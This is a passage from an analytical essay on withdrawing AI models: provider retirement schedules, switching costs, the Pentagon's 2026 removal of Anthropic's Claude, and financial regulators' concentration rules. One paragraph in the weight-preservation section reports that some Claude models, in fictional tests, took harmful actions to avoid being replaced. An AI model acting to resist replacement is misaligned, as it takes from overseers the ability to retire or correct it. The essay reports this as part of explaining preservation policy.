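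The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. According to Private DevOps, OpenAI was directing GPT-5 users to GPT-5.5 in mid-2026. By November it was directing them to GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because one named earlier might be out of date by the time customers moved. Longer notice therefore helps customers less than it seems to, unless they accept a replacement that will itself retire sooner.

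Providers rarely extend a model's retirement date, and Microsoft refuses individual requests to do so. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a model is shut down, which would suit a large company better than a small clinic.

Customers who have fine-tuned a model can lose more when it is retired. Fine-tuning means training a provider's model further on one's own examples, such as several thousand of a hospital's past letters. At OpenAI, a fine-tuned version shuts down on the same day as its base model, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers of the self-serve service will be unable to train a new one. After that date, a hospital that fine-tuned GPT-4o there won't be able to fine-tune the replacement through the same service.

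Microsoft has given customers more time. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that fine-tuned versions of these two models would now run until 31 March 2027, and that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens (pieces of words) through them. By May, Microsoft had moved the date to 1 October 2027. OpenAI's own customers could use this extension only by taking their training data to Microsoft and fine-tuning again, and new customers had to do so by 31 March 2026.

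### GPT-4o

GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, was for a long time the model that most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days because so many people objected. As O'Brien and colleagues predicted, companies hesitate to withdraw a model that people have built into their work. In this case, users were often attached to the model's manner. Anthropic has acknowledged that users also value some of its models for their character, even when a newer model is more capable.

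OpenAI was able to restore the model because it was still serving it to software developers. The users who protested had access to GPT-5, which OpenAI considered better, but many of them did not accept it as a fallback.

GPT-4o left ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. The next day a business customer asked on Microsoft's forum whether the smaller GPT-4o mini was about to disappear from Microsoft's service too, in Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, and wanted to switch "before my prod goes down". The confusion is understandable, because each route to the model had its own date:

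- VentureBeat had reported that OpenAI would end API access to GPT-4o in February 2026, with about three months for developers to migrate. Two dated versions outlived that deadline, and OpenAI now plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027.
- Microsoft upgraded standard deployments of two older versions to GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026, and scheduled the last version to retire on 1 October 2026.
- Fine-tuned versions at Microsoft can run until 1 October 2027.

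GPT-4o will thus have remained in use in some form for almost 20 months after ChatGPT dropped it. In the meantime, a person who missed the model could have used it through any app whose developer paid for API access. These dates show how many separate services would have to act to withdraw a model, but not how long an emergency withdrawal would take. OpenAI allows itself to shorten the notice for safety reasons, Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement, and Anthropic cut off Fable in an evening.

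### Moving forward and going back

Retirements are good evidence that providers can move large numbers of users from one model to the next. The outlook for replacement, the third act in the first section's list, is fairly good if the new model comes from the same provider, but moving to a rival is harder. The outlook for rollback is worse, because each retirement removes a version that users might need to go back to.

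When OpenAI reversed a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it still had the previous version available. Fable's users in June 2026 could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8 because Anthropic had not yet retired it.

One measure is the overlap, the time during which a provider serves both a model and its successor. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026 and stopped serving Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October, an overlap of 36 days. The overlap between Gemini 3.5 Flash and its successor was 79 days. Microsoft aims for about 90 days on its most widely available type of deployment, but only about 30 for customers with reserved capacity.

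A customer can return to the old model only if it discovers the fault before the overlap ends. Suppose the hospital switches to the new model on its first day and takes eight weeks to notice that the letters for one group of patients have been wrong. If the overlap is 79 days, the hospital can return to the old model the same day. If it is 36 days, the old model is already gone, so the hospital has to wait for a repair, try another model or write the letters by hand, and its withdrawal loss starts to grow. Customers who switch late, as many do, have even less time to discover a fault.

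A long overlap between old and new models costs money. Anthropic explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in line with the number it serves, and that it must retire old models to make room for new ones. Old models may also have weaker safeguards. Still, a provider could keep only the immediate predecessor available for six months, and customers who need to be able to switch back would probably pay for it.

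### Keeping the weights

A provider that stops serving a model can still keep its weights at little cost. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

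In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other way to prevent it. One reason Anthropic has adopted a less final form of retirement is that it hopes this will make such behaviour less likely. Another is the possibility, which it calls speculative, that models have interests of their own. Anthropic therefore interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences the model expresses, but does not promise to act on them.

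Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not committed to doing the same for other models. Counting retirements as completed withdrawals would misclassify Claude Opus 3, because people can still use it.

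For a customer in trouble, preserved weights are much less useful than a model still in service. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again "at some point", but has not said how quickly it could bring one back, or for whom. The hospital would need the old model within days, along with a record system that still works with it, and it has no right to demand either. The promise to preserve the weights would also lapse if Anthropic ceased to exist, one of the situations where customers might most want them.

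Anthropic can stop serving a dangerous model, but someone could steal the weights as long as the company keeps them. A promise to keep every model makes rollback easier but rules out deleting all copies of any model, so a provider that discovers something truly dangerous in an old model may have to break that promise.

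## Switching costs and the replacement of one provider by another

When a provider retires a model, most customers move to that provider's next one and keep their contract, account and security approvals. Customers who move to a rival have to replace these along with the model. The switching cost is the money and time they spend on the move and the quality they lose.

### Pricing a change of provider

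Suppose the hospital from the earlier sections wants a rival's model to write its discharge letters. An invented budget, with doctors' time priced at 80 euros an hour, might look like this:

| Part of the cost | What the hospital does | Euros | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Agrees terms and data rules with the new provider | 6,000 | 15 |
| Recertification | Repeats the privacy and patient-safety review | 10,000 | 20 |
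| Prompts and tools | Rewrites the standing instructions and the code that fills in the form | 8,000 | 10 |
| Retesting | Doctors check 1,000 letters, at six minutes each | 8,000 | 15 |
| Retraining staff | 150 doctors spend an hour learning the new model's habits | 12,000 | After the switch |
| Lost quality | Ten more letters a day need 15 minutes of rewriting, for 60 days | 12,000 | After the switch |

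The move costs 56,000 euros, and the hospital waits 60 working days for the first letter. The contract and the review account for less than a third of the cost but more than half of the wait. Hiring a second programmer would get the prompts rewritten sooner but would not shorten the hospital's wait in the reviewers' queue.

An hour of retraining per doctor may be too little if doctors keep checking for the old model's mistakes, as with the kidney patients' letters. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who studies how people come to trust machines too much. She worries that the risk of trusting them too much rises slightly just after a switch.

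The budget also holds only if the old model keeps running for those 60 days. If the provider cuts it off on the first day, the hospital also suffers the withdrawal loss calculated earlier, 8,400 letters. It can avoid most of that loss by doing the first four jobs in the table in advance for a standby model. That means spending 32,000 euros early and paying for the tests again whenever the standby model changes.

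### Switching easily while depending on AI

A firm with low switching costs may still be unable to manage without AI. A translation agency that has dismissed its translators may be able to change models within a day, but it can deliver nothing without a model. A bank might have the opposite problem if it has spent two years fitting one provider's model to a weekly report that an analyst could still write in an afternoon. Changing provider would be expensive for the bank, but if it gave up AI, an analyst would only need to spend an afternoon a week on the report.

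The hospital's figures can separate the two. Keep N for normal output and A for actual output, now counted τ days after the withdrawal, and let A₀ be the output without any model. Dependence is the gap N − A₀. Substitutability is the share of that gap which the rival has filled by day τ:

$$s(\tau) = \frac{A(\tau) - A_0}{N - A_0}$$

The hospital's dependence is 200 − 80 = 120 letters a day. On day 70, when staff are halfway through getting used to the rival model, the hospital is sending 140 letters a day, so substitutability is (140 − 80)/120, or 50 per cent. With a tested standby, substitutability would be 100 per cent after five days, but the dependence would be the same.

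### The order to remove Claude

The best-documented forced replacement of an AI provider took place at the US Department of Defense in 2026. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model the military approved for its classified networks, and until early that year the only large language model publicly known to run on them. Staff used it to summarise intelligence reports, search large datasets and write software. Claude was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses battlefield data and identifies targets. Palantir's technology chief told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

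The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. No American company had received that label before.

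Reports date the designation differently because it happened in steps. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* dates the announcement to 27 February. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that Anthropic received a letter on 4 March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates the formal designation to 5 March.

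In a memo of 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products in their Pentagon work.

Only Davies could grant an exemption. She would consider one only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative", and applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The department probably needed such a clause, but if a model is dangerous, these exemptions keep it running where a failure would do the most harm.

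### What people expected, and what happened

Estimates of how long a replacement would take ranged from minutes to a year and a half. Before the designation, an official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). In March, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in the war with Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said in a Reuters report carried by Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12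 to 18 months.

These people were partly talking about different jobs. Installing a model on a classified network may well take minutes. But CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported that Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven, because developers had built many of its prompts and workflows with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Security reviews followed, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

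The Reuters report also says the order sent some staff back to searching datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel and left developers facing the loss of agents they had built to sift through data. Some people put off the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, and one IT contractor said that career technical staff thought the order was "stupid". Futurism's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*, which relays a Washington Post report, says commanders said they would keep using Claude until they had a viable replacement.

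The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly too, expecting a settlement before the six-month deadline. If that agency was outside the Pentagon, going slowly may have been the right choice, because on 27 August a judge in California ruled against the administration's broader restrictions on Anthropic.

The Pentagon went ahead with replacing Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and by 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A spokesperson later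 said that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

The whole move took about seven months, well short of the 12 to 18 months Saunders described. He may have been describing an unusually difficult system, or reviewers may have hurried. The Pentagon certifies its own systems, so its leaders could prioritize these reviews, while a hospital that depends on an outside regulator could not.

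### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". That fits with a Marine Corps colonel's statement to Rozouvan and Barton on 20 March that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven.

Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono*, an Italian report published after the end of September, gives a different account. According to the report, the Pentagon used Claude to collect and analyse data for the Iran operation until a few days before publication, and the six-month transition overran by about a month because Claude still had to be removed from Maven.

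On 11 October, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a television interview that Anthropic's models had "already been replaced". Stan (2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*) does not report when Sankar thought the models had been replaced in Maven, so the interview is compatible with both versions.

Both could be partly true. Palantir might have made another model the default in Maven by early summer while some commands kept running older workflows that called Claude. Michael may also have meant that the replacement was available, not that everyone had moved to it. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to make the change sound easy. Records of the requests that Maven sent to Claude would settle the matter, but nobody has published them.

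### Time to withdraw and residual use

The time to withdraw should be counted from 27 February. Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October court filing that the decision came first and the reasons afterwards. Whatever that means for the decision's legality, agencies knew from that day that they were to stop. The end date is less certain, because MeriTalk places the halt after an appeals court ruling on 25 September, while on 11 October Sankar described the replacement as complete. Withdrawal therefore took between 210 and 226 days. Counted from Davies's memo, it took between 203 and 219 days, which is 23 to 39 days past her deadline.

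Michael's figure of 90 per cent is the only public figure for residual use. He gave it eight days after the deadline, so about a tenth of the work was still on Claude when the withdrawal was due to be finished. It is unclear what he was counting. If he was counting systems and the busiest ones moved last, much more than a tenth of the use could have remained.

The later statements also leave open the possibility of some continued use. On 20 November an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply chain work and uses that Anthropic prohibits, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer was narrower than the spokesperson's, and neither of them mentioned exemptions.

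Some use has also moved to places where the department would not count it. One official told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and got as much done at home in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The department's unclassified AI platform offered no API access, no way to build agents and no connection to email, and the official did not blame the replacement models for the difference.

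### How much the military lost

Sankar said that replacing Claude had no operational impact. Michael said the transition had "been great". He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Newer models may have fixed that by September, so the complaint doesn't necessarily conflict with Michael's account.

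None of this is a measurement. Sankar's company sells the platform, and he said in the same interview that customers' ability to switch models was driving its growth. The people who complained in March liked Claude and were speaking near the start of the transition. To estimate the withdrawal loss, the department would have needed to record something like how long analysts took to answer the same kind of query in February, April and September. If it did, it has not released the results.

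The department replaced a supplier without reducing its dependence on AI. On 9 March, the day Davies's memo reached senior leaders, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a letter making Maven an official programme with stable, long-term funding. According to Sankar, planning 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cuts the work from 4,000 hours to four. Even if he exaggerated the savings tenfold, planners could not maintain the current pace without AI, whichever company's model they lost.

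Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". Its staff can now choose among models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. That should make the next replacement easier if somebody has tested the important workflows on more than one of them.

### A commercial cutoff that did not happen

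Commercial customers seldom have to leave a provider by a fixed date, but users of Cursor, a popular programming tool, came close. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 for 60 billion dollars. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

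On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without naming a new end date. On 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, with stronger protections on how people may use the models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* adds that the deal also widened access to the more capable Astra models.

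The case therefore provides no figure for time to withdraw or withdrawal loss. An individual programmer could probably have switched easily, since the tool offers models from several companies. SpaceX develops its own Grok models but still accepted new conditions to keep OpenAI's. That suggests it did not regard its own models as a full substitute, although the companies may have had other motives. Clubic reports speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before a stock market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power.

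A programmer who spent October moving to another provider did the work for nothing. Some customers may take the next deadline less seriously, as with postponed retirements, and be unprepared if the provider keeps to it.

Customers can also switch to save money. Managers at Meta and Microsoft asked staff to use less Claude and more of the companies' own tools to cut bills of billions of dollars a year, according to a report in The Information cited by Punto Informatico. The companies presumably expect to save more than the switch costs them. But few companies have their own AI coding tool to switch to.

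To measure switching cost, an evaluator could send a week of a customer's real requests to a second provider and count how many of the answers pass the customer's usual checks. Even good data on how often customers change provider would be a poor substitute, because a customer who has stayed with one provider for three years may be trapped or satisfied.

### Whether a safety withdrawal would go the same way

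The Pentagon's experience arguably has little bearing on withdrawing a model for safety. The dispute was about contract terms, rivals were eager to take Anthropic's place, and the old model stayed available to the people replacing it.

The stated reason for the removal was security. Davies warned in her memo that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". The courts disagreed about how seriously to take such claims. The California judge found that one of the two legal designations was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it did so partly because Anthropic could in theory influence the model through training and updates.

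If officials believed the warning, they accepted a possibly catastrophic risk for seven months because they did not want to work without Claude. If they did not, this was a commercial dispute and the objection stands. The military's continued use of Claude in a war is easier to explain if officials did not believe the warning, although commanders may have thought stopping mid-war was more dangerous.

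The objection is strongest on speed, because in an emergency users would have to stop using the model before they found a replacement. The seven months would then be time spent working with whatever fallback they had, rather than the time needed to withdraw, and the withdrawal loss would be correspondingly large. But staff who believed a model was dangerous would probably delay less than staff who thought the order was stupid.

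Replacing a model takes the same rewriting of prompts, retesting and retraining whatever the reason for withdrawing it. Recertification might take longer after a safety withdrawal, because reviewers would want to know whether the replacement had the same fault. This is a realistic worry, since according to Anthropic several other models could do what the US government had objected to in Fable 5. The Pentagon had agreements with eight companies by May, but if all their models had shared the fault, its staff would have had to go back to using Excel until someone repaired it.

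## How financial regulators treat reliance on a few AI providers

The Pentagon was a single customer, and eight companies were ready to take over its work. If hundreds of customers had to leave one provider in the same week, its rivals might not have the capacity to serve them all. Finance has the most formal methods for measuring this kind of dependence because trouble at one bank spreads to others, as when a bank cannot send payments that other banks were counting on that day.

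Financial regulators also know more than regulators in most other industries, because they inspect banks regularly and can make them list their suppliers. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. According to the finance ministry, HM Treasury (2024), the committee has monitored reliance on outside suppliers since 2017, and on cloud companies in particular since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers directly, and in 2023 Parliament passed a law to allow that. Regulators are now applying the approach they developed for cloud companies to AI.

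Financial regulators use "concentration" to mean the extent to which a market's business goes to a few suppliers. Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime* explains that a critical third party is an outside supplier whose failure could affect the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. An exit plan sets out how a firm would leave a supplier without interrupting important services. British supervisors expect firms to plan for both an orderly exit and a "stressed" one, in which the supplier fails or suddenly cuts them off. Most model retirements allow an orderly exit, but the order against Fable forced a stressed one.

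### Why exit plans can fail together

Suppose ten banks use provider A's model to check payments for fraud, and each sends it 10 million requests a day. Two rivals, B and C, each have enough spare computers to handle another 15 million. Each bank has successfully tested its exit plan by moving its requests to B for a weekend. If A then shuts down, the banks will need to move 100 million requests a day, but B and C can take only 30 million between them.

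If n banks each need capacity d, and the rivals have spare capacity S, the share of the work that the rivals can take over is

$$q = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{nd}\right)$$

If one bank leaves alone, q is 100 per cent, but if all ten leave together, it is 30 per cent. Each bank ran its test honestly, but did so while the other nine stayed where they were. If A and B rent computers from the same cloud company and A stops because that cloud fails, B stops too and q falls to 15 per cent.

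Staff can run short as well as computers. Ten banks arriving at B together would be queuing for the same lawyers and engineers.

A shortage of computing capacity is a smaller problem when a provider withdraws one model than when the whole provider fails or a government bars it. When Anthropic disabled Fable, it kept the computers that had been running the model and could use them to serve Opus 4.8. If a whole provider were lost, a cloud company could rent that provider's machines to rival AI providers, which could limit casual use to make room for banks. Both steps would take time to arrange, but the banks would need their payments checked on the first day.

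### A concentration index and what it leaves out

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in per cent:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

It runs from almost 0, for a market with a great many tiny suppliers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. American merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Here is an invented market for the models that banks use:

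| Model provider | Share of banks' use (%) | Cloud it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | X |
| B | 20 | Y |
| C | 15 | X |
| D | 15 | X |
| E | 10 | X |
| F | 10 | X |
| G | 10 | Z |

The index for the seven providers is 2 × 400 + 2 × 225 + 3 × 100 = 1,550, so the market looks reasonably competitive at that level. The index for the clouds they run on is much higher, at 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400, because five of the seven providers run on cloud X, which carries 70 per cent of the banks' use. A bank that divides its work between C and D would lose both if cloud X failed.

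The right figure depends on the event. The index of 1,550 is a fair guide if A has to withdraw a faulty model, because at most a fifth of the banks' use stops, but it is badly misleading if cloud X fails. All three clouds may also buy their chips from one manufacturer. A halt in chip production would not stop any model already running, but it would keep rivals from adding the spare capacity that banks might need later.

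### What the Financial Stability Board wants to monitor

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions do not bind them. In November 2024, it warned that AI could amplify several weaknesses in the financial system, including dependence on third parties, markets that move together, cyber risk and faulty models (FSB, 2024). It thought existing rules dealt with many of these weaknesses.

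A year later came the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), which suggests what authorities could count. These are its indicators for reliance on AI suppliers:

| Subject | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Use of outside AI | Share of AI applications that third parties supply; share that use pre-trained models; share that run off the firm's premises; share of other bought-in software that relies on AI; firms' registers of AI suppliers; firms' notices of new AI suppliers; firms' notices of incidents at those suppliers |
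| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; firms' counts of critical applications from outside; AI services named in plans for rescuing or winding up a firm; AI services on banks' maps of what their critical operations depend on |
| Concentration | Number of AI services that rest on one provider or a closely connected group; number of critical services that do; market shares in models, hardware, infrastructure and data; exposure to particular countries; suppliers further down the chain that firms find through their own checks |
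| Substitutability | Price and performance of widely used services; estimated cost and time of switching; number of competitive providers; number of firms whose AI system comes from one company at several levels of the chain |
| Systemic importance | Number of systemically important institutions that use outside AI for critical operations; share of the sector's assets held by firms that do |

The estimated time to switch is the most useful of these indicators for judging whether a model can be withdrawn. Price and performance are easier to collect because public leaderboards publish them, but a top-ranked rival may still have no room for new customers. None of the indicators covers rivals' spare capacity, which is needed to calculate q. Elsewhere, the report proposes counting how many institutions use each popular model. The FSB wants this count because firms using the same model may buy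 and sell at the same time, but it would also show how many firms would have to switch at once if that model were withdrawn.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) reports that financial authorities collect little data on reliance on AI providers. Early in 2025 it surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected AI data every year, and none did so more often. By comparison, Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks. Authorities disagree about what counts as AI, and a bank that adapts a provider's model may report it as either bought in or its own. Authorities mostly accept banks' own judgement of which uses are critical. Their surveys seldom include AI providers, many of which are outside financial regulators' remit. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was studying substitutability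 in depth.

### The British survey

Some of the best public data come from a series of surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave. The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), covers 196 firms. But according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, and comparisons with 2024 are uncertain because the questions and the mix of firms changed.

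*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of all AI systems, up from 33 per cent in 2024 and 17 per cent in 2022. Their share of the systems that firms rated as highly material was 53 per cent, up from 35 per cent. These figures imply that a system from outside was about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material, whereas in 2024 the two were almost equally likely to be. About 77 per cent of firms claimed deep knowledge of their own systems, but only 24 per cent claimed deep knowledge of their suppliers' systems.

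The three largest cloud companies accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships that firms reported with cloud providers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The three largest suppliers of models through an API accounted for 54 per cent. The FSB reports that the top three model providers had 18 per cent and then 44 per cent in the two earlier surveys, though the categories may not match exactly.

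A top-three share measures concentration less precisely than a full Herfindahl index. A 54 per cent share is consistent with an index from about 970, if the three companies are equal and everyone else is tiny, to about 2,900, if one company has nearly all of that share. The survey also counts relationships, so a bank's small trial and its main fraud system may count equally.

Lewis Silkin adds that firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans.

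### Britain's critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties, usually on the regulators' advice. Regulators can then demand information from a designated supplier, assess its resilience and make rules for it. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) announced the first four designations, effective from 13 July, for the companies through which Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle serve British finance. Oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

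In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Form3, which processes payments, runs on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. This is expensive to build, but it directly addresses the risk of relying on a shared cloud. The FSB notes, however, that a firm with too many suppliers may struggle to manage them all.

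Early in 2026, members of Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Treasury and the regulators of exposing the public to "potentially serious harm" through their stance on AI, as Maddock-Jones reported in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. The committee recommended designating both AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). So far the Treasury has acted only on the recommendation about cloud providers. In October the head of the FCA told the committee that he was not asking for new powers over AI.

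### European and American rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has more detailed rules on leaving a supplier. Article 28 requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for computing services and give it to supervisors on request. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must also identify alternatives and have documented, tested exit strategies. Article 30 requires contracts for these services to include a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the customer moves.

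A register of contracts misses some AI use. The FSB points out that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, so a bank that downloads an open-weight model may have nothing to enter in the register.

European authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical, and one of the legal criteria is how easily a supplier can be replaced. Their first list, from November 2025, included 19 suppliers, among them AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and several telecoms and data-centre companies.

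Article 42 lets national authorities, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service or end their contracts if the supplier leaves a serious risk unresolved. The authorities must give the firms time to carry out their exit strategies. This gives financial regulators a power of withdrawal, but it works through the supplier's customers and is too slow for an emergency.

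American regulators work mainly through the banks. The Bank Service Company Act lets regulators examine companies that process data or do similar work for banks. In June 2023, the federal banking agencies issued joint guidance telling banks that hiring a supplier does not reduce their responsibility. It also said they should plan for moving the work to another supplier, taking it in-house or ending it. Neither the act nor the guidance provides for a published list of critical AI providers.

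### No AI developer on the lists

Neither the nine British designations nor the EU's first 19 include a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and no other jurisdiction is known to have designated one. Google and Microsoft also develop models, but regulators designated the parts of those groups that sell cloud services.

Overseeing cloud providers covers part of the problem, because many banks reach models through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft. But it would not have helped when AWS cut off Fable at Anthropic's request, because a bank can lose access to a model even if its cloud provider meets every resilience rule. Similarly, authorities could use Article 42 against a designated cloud company that resells a model, but not against an undesignated developer that sells to banks directly.

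Designating developers might also make withdrawal harder. These regimes exist to keep services running, and a developer that shut off a dangerous model overnight would cause the disruption they are supposed to prevent. Regulators would need to say in advance that safety withdrawals are acceptable, and insist more strongly that firms have fallbacks. The FCA's guidance of October 2026 already expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and understand any reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

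### How long firms could manage without a provider

No regulator appears to have published a figure for this from a survey or stress test. The nearest evidence is indirect. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This is good evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT to trade, but little evidence of what would happen to a bank that lost its fraud checks for a month.

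After the Fable order, the British government began assessing what the economy would lose if the United States blocked access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, relaying the Financial Times, quotes an official who expected damage from losing access "even for a few weeks". The government does not seem to have released the results. The assessment also covered less than a full withdrawal, because British firms would presumably have kept their older models.

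A supervisor could measure how long banks would take to switch away from an AI provider at fairly low cost. It could choose a provider, tell every bank that uses it to treat it as unavailable from the same hour, and have each bank send a stored day's requests to its fallback. The time until the last bank finished would include the delay caused by many banks sending requests to rival providers at once, which no bank can measure by testing alone.

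### Whether any of this threatens stability yet

Sceptics think banks use AI for work too peripheral for an outage to endanger anyone. If a tool that summarises documents stops working, for example, staff can read the documents themselves. In 2025 the FSB found that generative AI had "apparently limited use for critical functions", and in slides Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, describes adoption as "not yet transformational".

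The British figures partly support them. Firms rated only about 7 per cent of their AI systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16 per cent two years earlier. Although 80 per cent of full respondents had deployed AI agents, just 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades or initiate payments, even counting future plans. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) covers the Bank of England's warning about AI in its July 2026 stability report. It highlights a possible stock market bubble, cyberattacks and AI companies' debts as threats, but not reliance on model providers.

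The regulators reply mainly that generative AI is easy to adopt, so the FSB expects that it could spread quickly into core services. CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from a research centre at Cambridge, already calls AI "no longer a peripheral experiment" in finance. Firms also reported more highly material systems than in 2024, and the share of such systems fell from 16 to 7 per cent only because firms added minor ones faster. Ten respondents ran 62 per cent of the highly material systems. Forty per cent of firms rated critical dependence on third parties a high or severe concern, and 63 per cent expected to do so within three years.

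British government policy also pushes in this direction. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published the day after oversight of the four cloud companies began, calls for "rapidly scaled AI" across the sector instead of isolated pilots.

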